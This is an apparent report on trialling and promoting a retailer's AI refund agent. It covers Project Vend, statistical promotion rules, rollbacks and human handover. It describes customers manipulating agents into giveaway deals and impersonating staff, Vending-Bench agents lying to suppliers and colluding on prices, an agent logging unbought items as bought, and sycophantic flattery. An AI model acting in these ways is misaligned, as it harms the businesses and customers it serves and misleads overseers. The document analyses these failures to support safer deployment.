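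Anthropic gives no separate results for the two setups, so it's unclear how much better the second one resisted the reporters. The newsroom result makes the office profits less reassuring, because an agent that makes money from customers who have lost interest in tricking it may not profit from new ones.

### From a fridge to a public shop

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the machine in Anthropic's office was still running in spring 2026 and that Andon Labs had others at OpenAI and xAI. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, told Lichtenberg (2026) in June that he didn't think humans could run the machine much better, but he gave no figures. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* also describes a newer trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune, who asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried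 to break the agent. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. However, it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

Andon also moved on to larger businesses. In April it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna picks the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000. The shop had made no profit by August, and its balance had fallen to $60,000 by September. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini took in $5,700 in its first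 weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon's account that the purchases included 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

The losses alone don't show that the agents are bad managers, since new shops have setup costs and many lose money at first. The memory failures are more informative because they recur across different businesses and models. The café's agent forgot what it had already ordered. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. For months it gave warnings and extra training to an employee who was repeatedly late, and recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to search its memory for its own rules. A refund agent with the same weakness might pay the same claim twice, so the payment software should check for earlier refunds itself.

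Petersson says the agents do better in simpler businesses. If so, good results from the fridge are not strong evidence that an agent can run a shop with staff, a lease and the general public. Similarly, a retailer's tests of its agent on small refunds may not show how well it would handle account changes.

### How customers bargained, persisted and built on one another's deals

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives the fullest account of customer behaviour. It covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly intervened.

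In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. Andon changed the customers' names in its account:

1. Mark saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
2. Ben asked for 1,000 of the same credits. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but he corrected its arithmetic and it agreed to $50,000.
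3. Ben asked to pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, and the agent agreed to that too.
4. Adam ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.
5. After someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that it had sold goods costing $493,345 for $40. It later cancelled orders.

Ben's deal depended on Mark's, and Ben got it by persisting after the agent's first offer. A benchmark such as τ-bench would probably miss this, because each conversation starts with a fresh copy of the database and one customer can't exploit another's deal. The retailer's customers can tell each other online what they received, and if the agent is generous about one kettle, others may demand the same.

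Customers also influenced the agent in less obvious ways. One had asked it to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and Andon observed that it seemed to pursue high scores more than profit. Others copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only display names, so it couldn't tell the two profiles apart. No laptop was ordered, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

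Ordinary shoppers put pressure on these agents too, not just mischievous technology workers. Andon reports several attempts a day to fool each deployment, and an employee at Andon Market, which is open to the public, told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is ask Luna for a discount. Those customers know they are dealing with an AI, which may encourage them, but customers of any retailer that discloses its agent will know this too.

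The trial also tested the staff who supported the agent. Andon's staff handled refunds by hand, and once they didn't respond for more than half an hour while customers waited. The supervising agent wrote in its records, in capital letters, about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created a string of useless notes and tasks. In a simulation, the human colleague usually replies at once. A company that plans to send difficult refunds to staff should test what its agent does when they don't answer.

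Simulation can still reveal behavior that a small shop can't, such as collusion, because a single fridge in an office has no competitors. Andon's Vending-Bench runs a simulated vending business hundreds of times, sometimes against competitors. In these runs, according to Sources, Claude models lied to suppliers and coordinated prices with rival agents far more often than other leading models did.

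### What the design can and can't establish

A single conversation is enough to show that a customer can talk an agent into selling $50 of credit for $1. Project Vend is good at finding such failures. They are useful even though the models it tested are now old, because a company can turn each failure into a test for a newer model.

Project Vend is much weaker evidence of how often failures happen or what prevents them. The customers were few, and many of them enjoyed testing the agent, which probably made manipulation far more common than it would be among people seeking help with a product. Ordinary confusion may have been rarer, since AI researchers know how to write to a language model. Andon acknowledges that its choice of offices sacrificed some realism.

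There was also no control group. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staffing over the same months, and says there was no clean break between the two phases. It thinks the new procedures were among the most effective changes, which is plausible because they address the mistake of quoting prices without research. But this is the judgement of people who watched the project, and nobody tested it by running the new procedures with the old model.

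A retailer could run a better test by randomly assigning conversations to two versions of its agent that differ in one respect. Suppose the current version gives undeserved discounts in 10% of conversations, and the retailer hopes a new procedure will cut this to 5%. It would need about 430 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need to watch for customers who share a trick for getting discounts, because their conversations are not independent.

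Andon Market's results also depend partly on the judgement of a human clerk. He told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the sales floor unattended, so a company that removed him would get different results.

### A field trial for the refund agent

The retailer could run a field trial between its attack tests and the general release of the refund tool. For example, it might invite 200 volunteers, limit each refund to $50 and total refunds to $2,000, and stop after six weeks. Each limit addresses a problem that arose in Project Vend.

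The spending cap has to cover promises as well as payments. During Happy Hour, the agent's account held about $1,001, so it could not have spent $493,345, but it could still promise the goods. The agent later cancelled orders from people who were mostly playing a game, but a retailer might have to honour some orders like these. Its software should therefore also limit discount codes and store credit, and an employee should check the agent's replies for offers that its tools can't carry out. Since the software can't tell a correct refund from a wrong one, the retailer could release the $2,000 in portions of $500, with an employee checking the refunds already paid before each release.

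Volunteers know that the agent may make mistakes, and the retailer can give them a direct contact and promise to correct any error that costs them money. However, they are unlikely to be typical customers. The retailer could recruit some customers with ordinary orders, invite employees to try to cheat the agent, and report the two sets of results separately. It could not tell from combined results how the agent treats honest customers or how well it resists dishonest ones.

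Project Vend is a poor model for setting a trial's end date. Anthropic kept changing the setup, and expanded it to New York and London because employees there felt left out. By Anthropic's account, the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Running a trial this way does little harm when the product is snacks for colleagues, but a refund trial with no end date can become the normal service without anyone deciding that it should. Six weeks is long enough for the 30-day refund window to close on orders delivered in the first 12 days. A two-week trial would miss customers who claim late or claim again.

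Andon's August report is a better model for the written review. It gives the numbers of machines and users, quotes the conversations that went wrong, and concludes that the agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. Andon still opened a public shop the next year, which makes sense for a company whose purpose is to expose problems. A retailer that reached the same conclusion should keep its agent at its current stage of deployment.

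In its review, the retailer should also count every time an employee corrected the agent, and compare the results with the promotion rules it wrote before the trial. Andon's staff could read almost every customer conversation because there were so few, but there will be too many to read after a general release. A good result from such a small trial is also limited evidence, since $2,000 would pay for only 52 refunds of $38.

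## The Digital Apprentice and rules for earning and losing permissions

A retailer that has finished a field trial must decide whether the results justify letting its agent do more, and it also needs a rule for taking permissions away. Most autonomy scales describe what an agent may do at each level but not what evidence should move it between levels. In *The Digital Apprentice*, published in June, Weber and Taneja (2026) of the company Pheo propose a rule for these moves and write it as equations.

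### A separate tier for each skill

"The Digital Apprentice" gives an agent a separate tier for each skill and no overall rank. For example, a refund agent could answer questions about parcels by itself while an employee still approved every refund.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, Observe-only | Studies how people do the work; produces nothing | Guides the conclusions it draws |
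| L0, Sandbox | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, Draft | Produces work intended for use | Approves each item before it takes effect |
| L2, Autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Steps in when exceptions arise |

The refund agent's Draft stage corresponds to L1. L2 is the only autonomous tier, so $50 and $500 refunds would both fall under it unless the retailer defined them as different skills.

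To decide on a promotion, the company divides the agent's outputs for one skill into windows of equal size that don't overlap. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a tier if it meets these conditions:

- **Improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Low level:** the correction rate is at or below a set limit.
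- **Quality score:** a set share of the outputs reaches a minimum score. This applies only if the company has a validated way of scoring quality.
- **Authorisation:** a person approves the promotion, and the system records the approval.

The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only the approval. Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size or the limits. Suppose the retailer chooses windows of 50 refund decisions and a limit of two corrections. If staff correct 7, 5, 3 and 2 decisions in the first four windows, the agent qualifies after the fourth, because 2 is within the limit and lower than the 7 in the first window.

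The improvement condition can hold back good agents. An agent that needed no corrections from the beginning could never qualify, because it can't improve on zero. An agent with a steady correction rate of 2% would stay within the limit in 92% of windows, but would both stay within the limit and beat its result from three windows earlier in only 34%. An agent with a steady rate of 8% would stay within the limit in 23% of windows and meet both conditions in 19%. The improvement condition holds back the better agent far more often than the worse one, so the retailer would do better without it.

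The system lowers the agent's tier without human approval if the correction rate exceeds a separate demotion limit, or if incoming requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must again meet all the promotion conditions and get a person's approval.

At L2, however, employees no longer look at every output, so they will make few corrections even if the agent performs badly. The retailer would have to audit refunds at random to keep the demotion rule working. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and staff audit 5% of them, they complete one window of 50 each day.

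Weber and Taneja also check for drift, a change in the quality of the agent's work over time. They score several qualities separately and distinguish three causes of drift. If the experts have changed how they work, the agent should observe them again. If the agent has become worse, the company should roll it back and review more of its output. If the company has changed its standards, it should rescore the old results before comparing them with new ones. A retailer that extends its returns period from 30 days to 45 could otherwise mistake the agent's outdated refusals for a fault in the model.

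### What the pilot tested

The evidence comes from a small pilot on one openly available collection of professional material. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six qualities, including whether they were grounded in the source and gave a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when the Qwen model could only search the material and 0.957 after Weber and Taneja turned it into structured guidance.

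When the prompts switched to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a realistic next step was 0.770. A different method, which combined several candidate answers, raised that score to 0.905 and brought the average back to 0.957. This illustrates why a company should look at separate scores as well as the average.

The pilot provides no evidence for the promotion rule, because nobody promoted or demoted an agent in it. Weber and Taneja describe it as an illustration and acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The scores also come from one model rating another model's output, and were recorded before any person had checked it.

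### Reviewers who stop checking

A low correction rate can mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewers miss them. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests how many errors reviewers can miss. Anthropic's research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

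The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee handling the company's money. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the effect on a promotion rule could be large. If an agent gets 8% of refunds wrong and staff catch only 13.6% of those mistakes, staff will correct about 1.1% of all refunds, and the agent will stay within the limit of two corrections in 98% of windows.

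The retailer can estimate how attentive its reviewers are by planting 40 wrong drafts among the real ones and using software to stop the planted drafts from reaching customers. If reviewers catch 30 of the 40, a recorded correction rate of 3% suggests that about 4% of drafts need correcting. The retailer should also define "correction" so that it includes changing the amount of a refund but not changing "Hi" to "Hello".

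### AWS's trust score

AWS's 2026 design, *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, supplies many of the numbers that Weber and Taneja do not specify. It scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
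|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | None; every agent starts here | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Can execute and modify; software flags anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access; review happens afterwards |

To be promoted, an agent must keep its score above the entry level for a whole window. It loses the tier as soon as its score falls below the bottom of the range. The five-point gap between these levels keeps an agent near the boundary from repeatedly gaining and losing permissions. Safety has its own minimum, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a dangerous result. An agent that falls below this minimum or triggers the prompt-injection detector moves down immediately.

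A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the permissions by hiding tools that are not allowed at the agent's tier and blocking any call to them. Reviewers' decisions also affect the agent's safety score. If they reject 30% of its proposed actions, the score can't exceed 70.

The scoring has weaknesses that matter for refunds. An agent that completes 85% of its tasks correctly and gets full marks for everything else would score 96.25, enough for full access. The minimum for safety might not prevent this, because an agent can pay the wrong refund without using a forbidden tool or crossing a monitored boundary. The score also covers the whole agent, so thousands of correct answers about parcels could help it gain permission to change accounts. *The Digital Apprentice* avoids that problem by using separate tiers.

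A fifty-action window is also short. An agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month, taking one action in each, would fill it in about 22 minutes. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI systems, recommends slower promotion, with at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the next and eight before the last. A critical error or a shortage of people to check the agent's work causes immediate demotion. Any team member can also demote an agent without approval.

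AWS sells the platform its design runs on and reports no results from a company that has used the design. It calls the weights and tier boundaries a starting template. The gateway and the immediate demotion are sensible whichever supplier a retailer uses, but the retailer would need its own evidence for the weights and boundaries.

### How many clean cases a limit requires

Suppose the refund agent has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that still gives this record at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

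p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. It turns a limit on the failure rate into a number of cases:

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Even if all 52 refunds in the retailer's field trial were correct, the failure rate could therefore still be almost 6%. A bound of 0.1% may not be reassuring either, because it allows up to 100 failures a month at 100,000 conversations a month.

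The retailer has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it plans for 299 and one of them fails, it can't discard the failure and start counting again. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases to support the same 1% limit.

These figures assume that the retailer finds every failure and that future cases will resemble these. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For refunds, a sample in which an employee compares each claim with the order record is much stronger evidence than an absence of complaints, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

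A clean record may support even less when somebody is trying to make the agent fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous tasks with several steps. In one example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of a task's four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that the risk is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has passed, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

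A dishonest customer may be able to carry progress from one conversation to the next in the same way. He might get the refund agent to note on his account that a parcel is lost, then cite that note as proof in the next conversation. The retailer can make this harder if its software treats such notes as unverified until the courier confirms them.

### The danger of repeated checks

An agent that fails a promotion check usually gets another chance. Each new check gives a poor agent another opportunity to pass by luck.

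Suppose the refund agent has a true correction rate of 8%, and the retailer promotes it after any window of 50 with at most two corrections. The chance of zero, one or two corrections in a window is:

0.92^50 + 50 × 0.08 × 0.92^49 + 1,225 × 0.08^2 × 0.92^48 = 0.226

The agent therefore has a 23% chance of passing any one window. The chance that it fails ten windows in a row is 0.774^10, or about 8%, so it has a 92% chance of passing at least once. Requiring three passing windows in a row makes a large difference:

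| True correction rate | Passes one given window | Passes at least one of ten windows | Passes three in a row within ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4% | 68% | Over 99% | 83% |
| 6% | 42% | Over 99% | 34% |
| 8% | 23% | 92% | 7% |

Requiring three passes in a row mainly delays the good agent, which needs at least 150 cases instead of 50. But an agent at 6% still has about a one-in-three chance of passing, and the risk grows with each additional window. Over 50 windows, the agent at 8% would have about a 36% chance of passing three in a row. The retailer should therefore also limit the number of windows, and investigate an agent that keeps failing before giving it another chance.

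Checking a rolling window after every case makes the problem worse because it creates many more chances to pass. Weber and Taneja avoid this by using separate windows for promotion and allowing rolling ones only for monitoring. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulated education study, where checking the data 100 times raised a test's false positive rate from the intended 5% to 37.6%.

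#### A score that allows constant checking

Some tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed them for website experiments, where people like to watch the data arrive and stop when they see a result they want. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

The method is like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is bad. For example, suppose the retailer wants to rule out a correction rate of 8% or more and expects a good agent to have a rate of 2%. The retailer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.92 (about 1.065) for each decision that needs no correction and by 0.02/0.08 (0.25) for each one that does. It promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

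An agent with a true rate of 8% has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching that score, even if the retailer checks after every decision for years. A flawless agent reaches it in 48 decisions, and each correction adds about 22 more. An agent with a true rate of 2% needs about 90 decisions on average, fewer than the 150 needed for three windows.

Stricter limits still require more cases. To rule out a failure rate of 1% while expecting 0.1% from a good agent, the retailer would need 332 clean cases. A single check planned in advance would need 299, so being able to check at any time adds only 33 cases.

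The guarantee holds only if the agent's chance of success on the next case never rises above 92%, whatever has happened before. A month of unusually easy requests could break that assumption and give a poor agent a score of 20. The test also does not work for demotion. Bhardwaj and colleagues took a simulated agent past the threshold and then gave it 340 failures in a row, but its certificate remained valid. This is mathematically correct because the test limits the chance of ever issuing a certificate by mistake. The retailer needs a separate monitor to detect later failures.

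### Why small refunds say little about large ones

The rule of three applies to each group of cases separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about drug trials, where researchers can calculate a bound for each age group or sex. Suppose the refund agent handles 2,950 refunds below $50 and 50 above $200, all without a mistake. The upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1% for the small refunds and about 6% for the large ones. The retailer knows much less about the large refunds, which could cost it the most, but the combined record doesn't show this.

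Large refunds also involve different work. A $900 washing machine may have different return rules from a $38 kettle, and a claim for it may involve a delivery team or a repair report. People also have more reason to try to deceive an agent for $900 than for $38, so attackers may not appear until the retailer raises the cap.

The retailer can collect evidence on large refunds before letting the agent pay them. The agent records what it would have decided, and an employee makes the real decision without seeing the agent's answer. If the employee saw it first, agreement might only mean that the employee had followed the agent. With ten large claims a day, the retailer would need about a month to collect 299 cases. It could then raise the cap in steps, say to $100 and then $250, and watch for new kinds of fraud at each step.

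### Whether a record survives a new model or prompt

An agent's record describes the system that produced it, including the model, instructions and tools. Changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour, even if the company expects no effect.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction Anthropic added to its coding agent to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the change on April 16, 2026. After users complained about the agent, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's instructions.

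Neither promotion rule fully deals with this. Under Weber and Taneja's rule as written, a skill keeps its tier after a model change until monitoring detects a decline. AWS tests every change to the prompt, configuration or tools before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the new version. But AWS does not say whether a version that passes keeps the old version's score. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, grants autonomy for each class of task and demotes the agent automatically if, for example, a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit.

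Resetting the agent's record after every change would be excessive, and it would discourage the retailer from correcting a misleading sentence in the instructions. Singapore's framework ties the depth of a review to the kind of change. When deciding whether to expand the agent's permissions, the retailer could keep the old record as a reason to expect good results and require new evidence in proportion to what the change might affect. A new greeting might need only the standard tests. For a new model, the retailer should run it on past cases alongside the old one, then let it serve a small share of customers with a lower refund cap until it has its own record.

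Small declines are hard to detect. If a new version lowered the success rate from 97% to 94%, it would make twice as many mistakes, but the retailer would need about 750 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level.

### Three kinds of rollback

Any promotion rule will sometimes promote the wrong agent, so the retailer also needs a way to reverse promotions. People use "rollback" for three different operations, and one can succeed while the others fail.

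| What the company restores | Example of a trigger | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Software version: the earlier model, instructions and tools | Audits find more mistakes with the new version than with the old one | Return a small share of live conversations to the old version and time the switch |
| Permissions: the earlier limits on what the agent may do | The rate of wrong refunds passes the demotion limit, or an attack succeeds | Remove the refund tool at a quiet hour, check that a test refund fails, and check that requests reach staff |
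| Completed actions: the earlier state of an order or account | An audit finds a wrong refund or address change | Make the same mistake on a test account, then reverse it and check the records |

#### Software version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a software rollback worked in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Results from standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday, it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

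At 100,000 conversations a month, a retailer's agent would handle about 3,300 conversations in those 24 hours. If the retailer has changed its returns policy since the last release, restoring the old instructions would also bring back the old policy. A rehearsal would reveal this problem and show whether the supplier still offers the old model.

#### Permissions

A company can restore permissions much faster, because it only has to change the rules in the software around the agent. AWS's design includes an emergency stop that blocks every tool, typically within seconds and without a new release. For the refund agent, this would also block order lookups, so customers with simple questions would get no useful answer. The retailer should therefore also prepare a smaller step, such as removing the refund tool and returning refund decisions to the Draft stage.

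Removing the tool doesn't cancel refunds the agent has already requested. If 200 are waiting in the one-day queue, someone has to decide whether to release them or check them first. The rehearsal should include that queue.

#### Completed actions

To reverse an action, employees need to know what the agent changed and what was there before, so AWS's design records the state before each action. An employee can then restore an old delivery address in a minute, provided the parcel hasn't left. If a refund has already gone through, the employee can use the record to prove what happened but not to get the money back.

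### Actions that nobody can undo

Besides refunds whose hold has ended and changes to login email addresses, the actions that the retailer can't fully reverse include:

- sending a message, since a correction doesn't stop the customer from having read and relied on the first one
- showing one customer's address or order history to another
- refusing a valid claim, if the customer has already bought a replacement or given up

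In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of about a million tool calls sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. This is limited evidence that such actions are rare in customer service, because Claude made the classifications and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and by that standard a customer-service agent does something irreversible in nearly every conversation.

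These actions can be controlled effectively only before they happen. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish software that blocks a tool call from software that lets the tool run and then withholds the result. Withholding the result may hide a leaked address from the agent, but it can't reverse a payment. They also point out that a company must decide what happens when the check breaks down. For refunds, the software should in that case refuse the payment and send the case to an employee, because a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one.

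### Showing that the rollback works before promotion

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list rollback procedures and human oversight among the things to establish before deployment. They also observe that there is no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. The retailer therefore can't be sure that its tests would have caught a bad agent, which is a strong reason to rehearse the rollback first.

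The speed of the rollback also affects how large a risk the retailer can accept. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day of $38 each, and after a promotion it gets 5% of them wrong, which costs $1,900 a day. If the retailer needs two days to notice the errors and another day to restore the old version, the agent will have approved 150 wrong refunds worth $5,700. If the retailer can remove the refund tool within minutes of noticing, the total falls to about 100 refunds and $3,800. With the one-day hold, staff could still cancel about 50 of those.

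A retailer that first tries a rollback during an incident may discover that the old version no longer runs, or that nobody on duty has authority to remove the tool. It would be better to rehearse the rollback while the agent is still in the Draft stage. The rehearsal should also last long enough to test whether staff can handle the agent's work. If the agent normally decides 1,000 refunds a day and each takes an employee five minutes, a demotion creates more than 80 hours of extra work a day, and the retailer needs available employees who still know how to do it.

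## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and the handover to human staff

A retailer needs customer service employees even if it never demotes its AI agent, because some cases will always require escalation, which means handing them to a person with authority to decide them. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) both said AI had reduced their need for customer service staff. Klarna later went back to hiring people, and CBA withdrew its announced job cuts. Most of the public evidence comes from interested parties, so counts should be kept separate from estimates and opinions.

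### Klarna's figures from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Klarna published results from the first month of an assistant built with OpenAI (reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in 23 markets, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and were as satisfied as those who dealt with people. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna also estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and would improve profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

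The comparison with human agents would be fair only if both handled similar requests. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, 700 of them would have just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That is compatible with the earlier 11 minutes if employees handle several chats at once, or if the assistant mainly took short questions, in which case some of the time saved reflects easier work.

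One month is also a short period for a lender. Klarna's balances last about 40 days on average, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), so a customer who received a wrong answer about a payment in the first month might not have discovered the mistake before Klarna announced that month's results.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always reach a person. More than a year after introducing the assistant, Klarna still employed a few thousand agents through outside firms. It was trying out remote staff who logged in when they wanted to work, and hoped they would eventually replace those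 agents.

Siemiatkowski disagreed with the many headlines that described this as a retreat from AI, and said the assistant was getting more of the work (OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*). In November 2025 he said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees*, 2025). The hiring and the expansion are compatible, because a company can hire better staff for difficult cases while automating more of the easy ones. "Lower quality" was a judgement made in an interview, and the 853 agents and $60 million are again the company's estimates.

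Klarna's accounts neither confirm nor refute the claimed saving. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $58 million on customer service and operations, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Over the same period, its active customers grew by 8% and the value of their purchases by 18%. Spending therefore rose by about 5% per customer but fell by about 3% per dollar of purchases. This category covers more than customer service, and what Klarna would have spent without the assistant is unknown.

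Klarna's latest launch has been more cautious. On November 17, 2026, it gave a small group of early users a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant*).

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that talks to callers. In August, it confirmed to Information Age that the decision had been wrong.

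The bank and the union disagreed about whether the bot had reduced calls. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, relying on the union's account, reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union said the bank would not be open about its call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's statement gives no call counts either, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

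CBA said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The union says management admitted overlooking the possibility that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying in their roles, moving within the bank and leaving (The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*).

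Both claims about call volumes could be true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while customers made 4,000 more, staff would still have 2,000 more to answer. Even without that increase, 2,000 calls a week seem too few to explain 45 redundancies on their own. Forty-five employees working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of those calls. If each call took ten minutes, the bot would have replaced the work of about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, and staff do more than answer calls.

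The reversal is good evidence that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but it shows little about the voice bot, which may have answered its share of the calls well.

### Containment and resolution

The 2,000 calls measure containment. An agent's containment rate is the share of contacts that never reach a person, while its resolution rate is the share in which it solves the customer's problem. Companies like containment because they can count it immediately and convert it into staff costs, but a contained contact can still leave the customer's problem unsolved.

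Suppose the retailer's agent receives 10,000 contacts and 7,000 of them never reach an employee, a containment rate of 70%. If 15% of those 7,000 customers return with the same problem, the agent failed to help 1,050 of them and resolved at most 5,950, or 59.5% of all contacts. The actual resolution rate is probably lower, since some customers give up and others never learn that the answer was wrong.

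Returning customers may not lower the containment rate. If the retailer counts the 1,050 second attempts as new contacts and the agent contains 70% of them, it will have contained 7,735 of 11,050 contacts, which is still 70%. The retailer would see more contacts and might conclude that its customers had more problems.

The agent with higher containment can also be the worse one. If a second agent contains 62% of contacts and 3% of those customers return, it resolves 60.1% of contacts. That is slightly more than the first agent resolves, even though the second sends 800 more customers to staff. A retailer could raise the first agent's containment further by hiding the button for reaching a person.

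Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries reflects resolution more closely than its AI agent's two-thirds share of chats. However, a 25% drop could be from 20% to 15% or from 8% to 6%, for example, and these imply quite different resolution rates.

*Customer service shifts toward agentic AI* (Veiga, 2026), a report from an industry event, suggests that companies are putting less weight on call speed and on keeping customers away from staff, and more on solving problems. To measure whether problems are solved, the retailer can link contacts from the same customer about the same order for 30 days. It should also have an employee check a random sample of conversations that never reached staff, because a customer who wrongly believes that she has missed the returns deadline won't contact the retailer again.

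### What should trigger a handover

Safin and Balta distinguish fixed checkpoints, where the agent stops at a set step no matter how confident it is, from escalation, where the agent stops because it judges that it can't or shouldn't continue. They recommend escalation when an agent's reliability is uneven and nobody can specify the difficult cases in advance. A customer service agent needs both, and the retailer can build several of the escalation triggers into software.

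| Trigger | Example for the refund agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer request | The customer asks for a person or presses a button | The agent keeps offering help and never transfers the case |
| Subject | The kettle gave someone an electric shock | The customer describes the danger in unexpected words |
| Value | The claim exceeds $50 | The customer splits a large claim into small ones |
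| Signs of vulnerability | The customer mentions a bereavement or seems confused | Many vulnerable people give no sign |
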